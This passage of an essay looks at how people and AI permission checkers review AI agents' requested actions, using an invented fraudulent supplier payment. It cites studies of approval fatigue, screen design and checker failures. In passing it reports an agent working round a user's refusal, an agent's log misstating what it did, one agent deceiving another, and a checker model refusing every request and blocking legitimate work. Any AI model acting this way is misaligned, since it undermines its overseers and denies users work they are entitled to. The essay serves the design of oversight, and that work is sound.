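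Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review requests more carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause serious harm also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but they are a reason to doubt that real stakes alone would have made Anthropic's testers careful.

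According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. Users seem to become more willing to do this with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, drawing on separate research by Anthropic, reports that new users let the agent approve everything about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

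That isn't always carelessness. Wu and colleagues, citing the same kind of usage records, point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests some have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. Watching can reasonably replace step-by-step approval when the user can undo a mistake, but it works poorly for the clerk, who might notice a bad payment only after the money has gone.

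To see what happens when these habits go wrong, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from GitHub issue trackers, and classified the causes. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups.

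In most of the cases that involved the user's review, the user had turned the prompts off rather than overlooked a warning in one of them. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A firm that measures only how well its clerks answer requests would miss the clerk who has ticked "always allow payments to this supplier".

The 290 reports can't show how often review fails. Someone who refuses a bad command has little reason to write about it online, so the collection leaves out most cases where review worked. It also includes 83 reports of weaknesses that had not yet caused any demonstrated harm.

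### When a tired reviewer meets a deadline

Suppose the false 5 pm deadline reaches a clerk who has been approving payments all day. The clerk may be reading so little that they notice only the deadline and the director's name, which would then have more influence than they would have had that morning. But if the agent has called every request urgent for a month, the clerk may no longer notice the word "urgent".

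The evidence that fatigue makes urgency more powerful is mostly theory and personal accounts. In the drift-diffusion example, hurrying lowered the catch rate more than twice as much for a clerk who already leaned towards approval as for a neutral one. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about having three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. But both had real deadlines of their own and weren't responding to an agent's claim.

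The hospital's phishing test is weak evidence in the other direction. Staff fell for more of the fake emails in the morning than in the afternoon, when they were presumably more tired. But they may deal with more email in the morning, and the result covers all the fake emails, not just the urgent ones.

There is more evidence that people stop noticing constant urgency, although it comes from studies of warnings, not deadlines. People learn to ignore warnings even though they are designed to attract attention. Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which most participants carried on with an online banking task despite increasingly alarming warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* reports, based on two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, that habituation to ordinary notifications can spread to security warnings that look or work like them. If a finance agent marks every invoice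 as urgent, the clerk might therefore respond less both to its deadlines and to the firm's own alert about an unfamiliar account.

The university phishing records that Hydari and colleagues analysed seem to conflict with this, because people who had clicked once were especially likely to click again when the next email used the same cues. But the university ran only a few campaigns a year, so people had little chance to get used to those cues.

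Even if the clerk does stop noticing deadlines, that removes a reason to hurry without adding a reason to look up the account number. The clerk may still approve the payment out of habit, as can also happen when a clerk ignores a warning.

This can also make a weak checkpoint look resistant to urgency. Suppose a false deadline makes reviewers miss a quarter of the bad requests they would otherwise have caught. At the rates Anthropic measured, the catch rate would fall from 17% to about 13% early in a session, but only from 5% to about 4% after 50 prompts. A firm that tested only tired reviewers might conclude that urgent wording hardly affects them, when they were already missing about 95% of bad requests without it.

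## Choosing what the reviewer sees

A clerk who reads only part of each request will mostly read whatever comes first on the screen. Partial reading seems to be common. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. If the finance agent writes its own request, a clerk doing a spot check will probably see the 5 pm deadline and the finance director's name but miss the new bank account. The firm can reduce this risk by having ordinary software build the screen from its own records.

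### The payment request, rewritten

In this invented example, the agent's version reads, "Supplier payment of $48,000 due by 5 pm today. The finance director has agreed. Approve?" The table shows the same request with the most reliable information first.

| Part of the screen | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay $48,000 to the account ending 7731, for the supplier's invoice 2209. This firm has never paid that account. |
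| Instruction to the agent | "Pay approved invoices when due, using the accounts in our supplier records." (Accounts manager) |
| If you approve | $48,000 goes to an account that is not in the supplier's record. The bank may not be able to get it back. |
| If you refuse | The invoice stays unpaid for now. The contract allows another 30 days. |
| Claim: payment is due at 5 pm today | From an email received at 12:04. The contract contradicts it. |
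| Claim: the finance director has agreed | From the agent. The director approved the invoice last week, before the account changed. |
| Claim: the supplier has a new account | From an attachment to the same email. Nobody has confirmed it. |
| The agent's reasons | Closed until the clerk opens them |

The top line doesn't call 7731 "the supplier's account", because nobody at the firm knows yet whose account it is.

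### The action, the instruction and the consequence

The top line should come from the payment form that the software will send to the bank, since an agent's description of its own work can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use a web-browsing agent. One employee read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Hossain and colleagues also recommend another check if any detail changes after the review. If the agent changes the account number after the clerk approves the payment, the approval should no longer count.

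The clerk next sees the original instruction, word for word, because they may misremember it, or may never have seen it if another department assigned the task. Hossain and colleagues tested how much their monitor, a program that tracks what an agent does and where its data came from, depends on having the instruction. The monitor caught 69 of 80 cases in which only the earlier steps revealed that the agent was about to break the user's rules. Without those rules, it caught 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A person has the same difficulty, because sending a file to an auditor is wrong only if someone has said that the auditor shouldn't have it. An instruction as loose as "deal with this month's invoices" would give the clerk very little to compare the payment with.

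The screen should describe the action's consequence in one or two plain sentences. Hossain and colleagues' version describes the effect of an action without calling it a violation, which leaves the judgement to the reviewer. The screen should also state what happens if the clerk refuses. In the hospital's phishing test, threatening a loss influenced people more than urgent wording did, so a clerk who can't see what would happen if they refused may accept the agent's warning that the supplier will halt deliveries.

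### Labelling deadlines and approvals

The rewritten screen states the deadline in the same flat words as everything else. Software can do this with a template that gives the claim, its source and what the firm's records show. The agent should not do the rewriting, since it may have written the urgent version. The screen should still include deadlines, even though deleting them all would be simpler, because some are real and the clerk needs to know about them.

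Flat wording also carries a risk, because pushy language makes some people suspicious. If software reduces a frantic email to "Due: 5 pm today", it removes that warning sign and makes the sender's claim look like the firm's own information. A neutral restatement is therefore safe only with the source beside it, and the clerk should be able to open the original email.

The label also has to distinguish a claim that the records contradict from one that nobody has checked. The records contradict the 5 pm deadline, while the new account is only unconfirmed and could be genuine. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a checklist that showed which requirements the agent had failed to meet. One participant preferred it to two other designs because those conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

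There is little direct evidence on how people respond to source labels of this kind. At the hospital, a general "EXTERNAL" label had no reliable effect, while explicit phishing warnings had a large one. This suggests that a label like "the contract contradicts it" will work better than "unverified content". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that tying each piece of evidence to the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. But the reviewers in that study were AI models, so the result doesn't show that such labels help people.

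If most claims are labelled "not confirmed", clerks will stop noticing the label, as they do with other repeated warnings. So the software should look up whatever it can, such as due dates and past approvals, and use the label only for claims it can't confirm. A "confirmed" label could also mislead clerks, since a tick beside a real 5 pm deadline might make the whole request look sound when the new account is still unconfirmed.

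### The agent's own argument

The agent's reasons come last because a plausible explanation can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer. In another study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's finished work. People spotted 39% of the wrong answers when the screen showed a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it showed a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so some of that gap may reflect difficulty. But people who accepted wrong answers often defended them by pointing to the agent's method, as one did in writing, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

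Some reasons are worth keeping on the main screen. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. By that standard, "the contract gives the due date in clause 4" can stay because the clerk can look up clause 4 in a few seconds, but a paragraph on the importance of good supplier relations can't, because the clerk has no way to check it.

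Leaving out the agent's account would also cause problems. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study felt lost when they couldn't see how the agent had reached its result, and the account may contain information missing from the firm's records. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests removing or summarising an agent's account before another AI reviews the work, but for a different reason. Detailed accounts made its AI reviewers too suspicious, raising false alarms from 39% to 60% while missed errors fell only from 1.4% to zero. An agent's account can apparently make a reviewer either too trusting or too suspicious. Keeping the account closed until the clerk has read the facts seems a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested that arrangement on payment requests.

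### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues' study is the best test of these choices. They compared four screens, the plainest of which was the conventional prompt that let through more than half of unsafe proposals. They showed each screen to a different group of 20 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 80 people and 960 decisions. In the table, d' (discrimination) and c (leaning towards approval) come from the pooled counts.

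| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | d' | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Original permission and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

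Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens held identical facts and differed only in how they were organised. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the facts may have helped a lot or not at all. People decided about five seconds faster with the organised screen, which is still a modest reason to prefer it.

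Volunteers with the fullest screen were better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones than those with the plainest, and leaned much less towards approval. Their better discrimination (a d' of 1.77) would have raised the share of unsafe requests they caught from 45% to about 65% if false refusals had stayed at the plainest screen's rate of 8.3%. They actually caught 76%. The other 11 points came from a greater readiness to refuse, which also raised false refusals to 14.2%.

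The change in leaning is more certain than the change in d'. If every decision were independent, the standard error would be about 0.14 for the fall of 0.57 in c and about 0.28 for the rise of 0.52 in d'. The true uncertainty is larger because each volunteer made 12 decisions, which are not independent of each other. The fuller screens may therefore have mainly made people more willing to refuse.

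When bad requests are rare, making reviewers readier to refuse mostly adds refusals of sound requests. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are bad, then at these rates reviewers using the fullest screen would stop about three more of them than reviewers using the plainest. They would also refuse about 58 more sound requests and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. That tradeoff is worthwhile for $48,000 payments but not for $50 payments. In practice, reviewers who seldom see a bad request would probably be more inclined to approve with either screen.

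The fullest screen did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 of those requests with it, and 7 of 30 with the log. The clerk could easily face such a chain. If the agent has already copied the new account number from the email into the supplier's record, a line reading "matches the supplier record" would be accurate but would not help the clerk. The screen would need to show that the agent changed the record at 12:10 that day.

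The volunteers also saw only accurate statements of consequence. A working system has to produce those statements itself. In a separate test of 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed seven and gave no verdict on six more. With part of the event record missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 cases that depended on earlier steps. A clerk who has learned to trust the consequence line might be worse off when it is wrong than a clerk who never had one, so Hossain and colleagues insist on links to the underlying evidence.

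### Warnings and false confidence

An easier option is to leave the request as it is and add a warning. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people who used AI agents for everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or comparing travel options. The participants did not know that the agents had been tampered with to mislead them. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

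| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25% |

Interrupting people seems to help, but three-quarters of those who got the alert still noticed nothing. The difference between the reminder and the alert is small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives two sets of group sizes, about 100 people for each warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the precision of these figures is unclear. Because every task involved a misleading agent, the study can't show how often the alert would make people doubt an honest one. It also measured whether people noticed something wrong, which is only one step towards refusing a request.

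The alert helped most where people could check the output easily. For cover letters, noticing rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the alert. For travel options, which take more work to compare, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An alert about the clerk's payment should therefore show the old and new account numbers side by side, so that the clerk can compare them easily.

**A warning can also reassure people.** Those who missed the problem often trusted the system more after seeing a reminder or an alert. One said the alert had made them more aware of threats, "which improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes might reassure a clerk in the same way, whereas a fact about the payment, such as "This firm has never paid that account", would not.

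Knowing the field didn't help either. Technical professionals noticed slightly less than other users with all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this an expert's paradox, but the gaps are only three or four points and could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that a clerk's years of experience with invoices don't replace the need for a better screen.

Better screens can also give reviewers false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined their checklist with links to the evidence and compared it with the agent's ordinary log, again with 12 people. Those who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new screen and 73% with the old. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old.

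With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just statistically significant. The likely cause is the checklist, which put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. On the payment screen, a tick should appear only where the firm's own records support it.

### Asking for a judgement first

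All these designs let the clerk see the agent's proposal before thinking about the payment. Cognitive forcing designs interrupt quick acceptance, most directly by making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one, helped by a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it and some had to click to see it.

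Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once, but people still followed some bad suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants rated the most effective designs worst. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the clerks who most need these designs may benefit least from them.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a setup closer to an approval request. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained a planted error. Depending on the condition,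 people identified an assumption behind the plan, considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both or did neither before giving a final verdict.

People asked to look for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people asked to consider a changed step accepted it most often, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no question. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and for differences between people, the order reversed, and looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of a correct verdict compared with no question. They still recommend asking about assumptions, but a firm can't tell which question to use from results that change direction like this.

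The clerk at a checkpoint already knows what the agent wants, so asking "Should we pay this?" before showing the details would achieve little. It would be better to ask "Which account should receive this payment?" while showing the supplier's record and the 12:04 email and hiding the agent's choice. A clerk who picks the old account then has to work out why the agent picked another. If software can compare the two account numbers, it should, and the firm can keep the question for decisions that need judgement.

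A firm might require only the reviewers who rely most on the AI to answer before seeing its advice. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed much of the AI's bad advice early in a session tended to keep doing so. On hard, timed puzzles, the half of participants who relied on the AI most scored about 55% when they saw its advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about as well either way. This was an exploratory analysis of one set of puzzles, but it suggests that a firm need not impose the extra step on everyone.

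But using it for only some requests could backfire. When there were no timers, people who got a random mix of arrangements followed more bad advice on the advice-first puzzles than people who always saw the advice first. If a clerk has to think hard about one request in ten, the other nine may get less thought than before.

### Whether these screens would resist a false deadline

Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Li and colleagues varied how urgent the wording was. Li and colleagues asked people how stressed they had felt, and stress didn't predict noticing: the rate was 8.35% among the less stressed and 8.15% among the more stressed. This is weak evidence about deadlines, because stress and time pressure don't always occur together.

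The case for the rewritten screen therefore rests on how a false deadline gets the clerk to believe it and cut the review short. The source label should be the most useful feature against manufactured urgency because it shows the contract's due date, which directly challenges that belief. Putting the action and its consequence at the top should help even if the clerk still hurries, because those lines come from the firm's records and don't change with the agent's wording. Collapsing the agent's argument by default hides some of the pressure, including threats that no label covers.

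Asking reviewers for their own judgement first has the closest to direct support. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle study, timers increased overreliance less when people answered before seeing the advice. But the researchers set those timers, and a clerk may react differently when the deadline comes from the party asking for the money.

Hurry could also reduce the benefit. Volunteers took twice as long with the fullest screen as with the plainest, and rated it considerably more demanding. A clerk who believes the 5 pm deadline may read only the top lines. A label also can't help if the pressure comes from elsewhere, such as a phone call from someone claiming to be the finance director. The fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2% is therefore best read as a result for calm requests. Under a false deadline, the gap between the screens could be narrower, or it could be wider if hurry increases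 unsafe approvals more on the plain screen.

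## Choosing delays, second reviewers and independent confirmation

Even with a good screen, the clerk may still be deciding alone, late in the day, about a payment that seems to be due in half an hour. The firm can also change these conditions by choosing which requests reach a person, how long those requests wait, who else reviews them and which facts someone must confirm first. These procedures address different weaknesses.

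| Procedure | Weakness it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by harm and reversibility | Shortage of time, approval fatigue | Some bad requests never reach a person |
| Automated first check | Approval fatigue | Wrongly blocked work, and misses of its own |
| Minimum wait | Hurry caused by a false deadline | Delay to every sound request it covers |
| Refusal when time runs out | Pressure from any deadline | Sound requests that nobody answers |
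| Second reviewer | Persuasive wording, approval fatigue | Another person's time |
| Independent confirmation | Persuasive wording | A phone call, and sometimes a day's delay |

### Sorting requests so that few reach a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one set of rules blocks the most dangerous actions, a second set lets low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. The rules depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. The manufacturing firm might forbid its finance agent to change the list of approvers, let it pay up to $500 to accounts the firm has paid before, and have the clerk decide on any payment to a new account.

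Sorting requests first can save a lot of time. A clerk who spends four minutes on each of 1,000 requests needs about 67 hours, but only four hours if sorting leaves 60 requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approves commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage they can do. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how three of Anthropic's customers divide up the work. At the self-driving company Nuro, an engineer's prototype approved about 90% of actions as routine and sent sensitive ones to a person. A manager at Garner Health set the software not to approve messages to other people. These are a vendor's success stories, and they don't include the number of bad actions that got through.

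Sorting also limits how many bad requests the clerk can catch. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 requests are bad and the clerk catches 5 of them when reviewing all 1,000. If only 8 of the 10 are among the 60 that still reach the clerk after sorting, the clerk has to catch more than 62.5% of those 8 to beat the old result. That seems achievable when the clerk has four minutes for each request and about one in eight is bad. But fewer prompts alone didn't raise the catch rate in Yan's experiment, so the firm should measure the clerk's catch rate after sorting.

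The software should sort payments by facts from the payment form and the supplier's record, not by deadline. If calling a payment urgent gets it a lighter review, everyone, including the agent, has a reason to call payments urgent. The software should also apply spending limits to the day's total as well as to each payment.

A firm can also make some actions easier to undo. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that runs a command, reports its effects to an AI approver and keeps the result only if the approver allows it. The finance agent could similarly schedule a payment for the next morning, so that anyone in the accounts department could cancel it overnight. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. For a scheduled payment, the prompt could read, "You can cancel this until 9 am tomorrow."

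### What an automated first check can judge

An automated check doesn't tire, and Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much worse results with a subtler kind of mistake. They gave three coding agents, each with its own AI checker, 128 tasks such as clearing out old files or restarting services. Each task had a fixed set of items the agent was allowed to change.

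| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 |

None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The two studies' results probably differ because Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, while 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in this study were wrong only because of a rule that nobody had given the checker. One such rule was that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

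When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of those 132 actions, down from 67% to 92%. They also blocked fewer authorised actions, so they had become better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. The researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, so these results are close to a best case. Even so, a firm should probably write down its rules before it pays for a stronger model. Ordinary software can apply a rule such as "Pay only accounts that were in the supplier's record before this invoice arrived", however urgent the request sounds.

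AI checkers are useful for questions that need judgement, but wording can sway them too, as Smith and colleagues found when one agent set out to deceive another. The order of the options can also matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that on one task Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 89% of the time when a gamble came first and 1% of the time when the safe option came first. This result is a reason to try an AI checker on the same request in several wordings, although the task did not test urgency or authority.

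One precaution is to hide outside material from the checker. The Claude Code and Qwen Code checkers see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's tool results. This shields them from some planted text but also deprives them of evidence. In a separate comparison across nine models, with the rules already stated, showing tool results to the checker cut misses from 9% to 2%.

An AI reviewer can also overturn decisions that were right. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) found that an explicit list of permitted actions stopped one of two AI models from overturning correct decisions, but that model also declined to make useful corrections. At the payment checkpoint, it seems safest to let the AI check refuse a request or pass it to the clerk, but not overturn the clerk's refusal.

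### Minimum waiting times

A minimum wait keeps the approve button inactive for a set period, so the clerk can't speed up the payment by skipping the comparison with the supplier's record. That should reduce the hurry that a false deadline causes. It won't help a clerk who has sixty more requests in the queue, and a clerk who has stopped reading can come back and approve the request when the button becomes active.

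Most of the evidence for waiting shows that people make worse decisions when they hurry. The World Economic Forum's *This one simple technique can help you avoid online scams* describes experiments, each with more than 200 people, on telling real websites from fake ones. People with about ten seconds to decide did worse than people with about twenty, although the two groups came from separate experiments. In the last experiment, the researchers told half the participants to work as quickly as possible and the other half to take as long as they needed. The hurried half did worse and remembered fewer of the 15 tips they had just read.

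None of this shows that a mandatory pause helps someone who wants to be finished. The closest test is Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, but the drop in overreliance it found is a combined result for the 30-second wait and two other designs.

A wait makes sense only if it is long enough for a particular check. Comparing two account numbers might justify four minutes, while reaching a supplier might take until the next working day. The firm should limit long waits to cases such as the first payment to a new account, because most requests are sound and people will look for ways around a delay that seems pointless. A wait can also create genuine urgency. If the clerk can't approve a 4:30 request until 4:50, only ten minutes remain before a 5 pm cut-off, so the agent has to submit such payments earlier in the day.

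### Refusing when time runs out

The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. If silence counted as approval, a bad payment could go through just because reviewers were busy. Leaving the request pending is safer, and most agent software already does that. Automatic refusal at a stated time goes further, because it closes the request and lets the next reviewer see that the agent is asking again. It also makes the deadline less useful as pressure, since a payment that nobody has approved by 5 pm is refused.

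How much blocking by default disrupts legitimate work depends on how often the default applies. Yang and colleagues tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code's checker. The model refused to judge any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second, more careful stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. The checker approved only 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 10, but in a separate set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 of 224. Similarly, an accounts department that let most requests lapse would stop most of the bad ones but leave many suppliers unpaid. The firm should therefore count lapsed requests separately from refusals.

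Refusing a request can also be unsafe. A late payment may cost a small fee, but if an agent asks to switch a failing cooling system to its backup, doing nothing could ruin the equipment. For actions like that, the firm has to decide in advance what state the system should fall back to.

Agents don't always stop after a refusal. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The software in *Shall We Approve?* instructs a blocked agent to choose a safer alternative and not to retry the same operation in another form, though the agent may not obey.

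According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval when auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Some of the most doubtful requests may therefore go to people, who were the weaker check in Anthropic's test. The approval screen should at least show them which actions were already blocked.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first misses, and together they catch 60% + 24% = 84%. But if both read the same deadline and the same mention of the finance director, the second is likely to miss many of the same requests. If the second catches only 20% of what the first misses, together they catch 60% + 8% = 68%.

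Whether a second reviewer is worth paying for depends on the size of the payments. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and the first reviewer also refuses 8% of the sound ones, the second reviewer sees about 915 requests, which cost about $2,745 to review at $3 each. An independent reviewer stops 2.4 more bad payments on average, which covers that cost if the typical bad payment exceeds about $1,140. A reviewer who shares the first one's framing stops 0.8 more, so the typical bad payment has to exceed about $3,430. Both figures ignore the cost of refusing more sound requests.

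The first reviewer may also pay less attention, knowing that someone else will look. If the first reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 50% and the second still catches 20% of what the first misses, the pair catches 60%, the same as one attentive reviewer working alone.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' mistakes overlapped with auto mode's. The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not 6. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two clerks reading the same screen presumably have more in common than a person and a program, so their mistakes may overlap even more.

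Hospitals have long used second checks, and many require two nurses to verify certain medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The study's researchers questioned whether this 29% reduction mattered clinically. Double-checking also adds to nurses' workload and spreads responsibility between them.

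A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies it covered had not defined or examined how independent the two checks were. In practice, the checks may often not be independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes a range from truly independent checks to "primed" ones, in which the second nurse does more confirming than checking. It lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles.

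The firm can make a second review more independent by showing the second reviewer the payment form and the supplier's record, but not the agent's deadline, the director's name or the first clerk's decision. Keeping the second reviewer's queue short would also help, since a second tired reviewer adds little.

### Consulting a colleague about an order

A reviewer can also ask a colleague before deciding. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes two hospital experiments that are the best-known evidence on this.

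Charles Hofling and colleagues had a researcher phone 22 nurses on night duty and pose as a doctor none of them had met. The caller ordered 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually a harmless sugar pill labelled with a daily maximum of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules forbade giving medicine on a telephone order, yet 21 of the 22 nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them.

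In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another order for an overdose. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor, the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only two of the nurses started preparing to give the dose.

The chance to discuss the order may explain the drop, as JoVE, a publisher of science videos, claims, but Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, and the nurses' familiarity with the drug could have mattered more. A nurse who knows how much Valium is dangerous doesn't need a colleague to point it out. Interviews with Hofling's nurses suggest consultation would have helped only some of them. About half of those who complied had not noticed the overdose, so they had no reason to ask anyone. The rest had noticed but assumed a doctor's dose must be safe, and a colleague might have changed their minds.

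Having colleagues in the room does not guarantee that someone will stop a wrong order. In a 2020 experiment that Simply Psychology also describes, an actor playing a senior doctor gave a wrong drug order to 48 teams treating a simulated child, and 24 teams followed it. The teams that did so tended to be those whose members challenged each other poorly.

Unlike the nurses, the clerk reads a claim about a director and doesn't have to refuse the director in person. The clerk's situation is most like Hofling's experiment when the account is unfamiliar and nobody is around to ask. The firm can make it more like Rank and Jacobson's by showing the account's history and naming a colleague who will answer questions until the bank's cut-off. It shouldn't rely on clerks' assurances that they would refuse. When Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they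 would not give the drug.

### Confirming a claim through another channel

Independent confirmation, which the FBI advises for account changes, depends least on the clerk's judgement, because even a persuasive request can't change what the supplier says on the phone.

When a clerk phones a supplier to confirm an invoice, the clerk has to make the call and use a number from a record that predates the request, because an agent that has accepted a false account number may also have accepted a false phone number. The question has to cover the fact in doubt. A supplier whose invoice a fraudster has altered will truthfully answer yes to "Did you send us an invoice?", so the clerk should ask which account the supplier uses. The same rules apply to a call to the finance director.

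Forged emergency data requests show what can happen without such a check. Police in the US can use an emergency data request to ask a technology company for a user's data without a warrant when someone's life is in danger. Stahie (2022), in *Hackers Use Fake Emergency Requests to Steal Data*, reports that Apple, Meta and Discord were among the companies that gave user data to hackers who sent forged requests. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) explains that the hackers used hijacked email accounts belonging to police departments and government agencies. The forged requests therefore came from genuine addresses, and companies struggled to identify them because the country has about 18,000 police organisations.

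The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) reports that in December 2023 criminals sent fake requests stating that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company handed over the information immediately. The wording combined urgency with authority. The FBI warns that criminals use the need for speed to "shortcut the necessary analysis".

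The FBI advises companies to look for altered signatures and for legal codes that don't fit the country, and to contact the sender and the originating authority if they become suspicious. Contacting the authority is more useful, because a reply to the sender may reach someone who has hijacked the sender's account. The advice also calls for confirmation only when someone is suspicious, and the most convincing forgeries don't arouse suspicion. Requiring the clerk to confirm every new account avoids that problem.

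Details inside a request should not count as confirmation either. PayPal refused one forged request that included a case number and a legal code for verification. These reports describe some forgeries that worked and one that failed, so they can't show how often companies that confirm requests catch forgeries. The case for independent confirmation is based on how the frauds worked and on official advice, not on an experiment.

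KrebsOnSecurity, a news site on computer crime, reported in 2022 that many security experts called forged emergency requests a fundamentally unfixable problem. The clerk's problem is much easier because it involves one supplier, whose number is already on file. The check takes a few minutes if the supplier answers and perhaps a day if nobody does.

### A route for real emergencies

The main objection to these safeguards is that some emergencies are real. A supplier may be about to halt deliveries, or someone may be stealing from the firm's account while the approver is asleep. If the only choices are a full review and no action, people will eventually bypass the review, sometimes with good reason.

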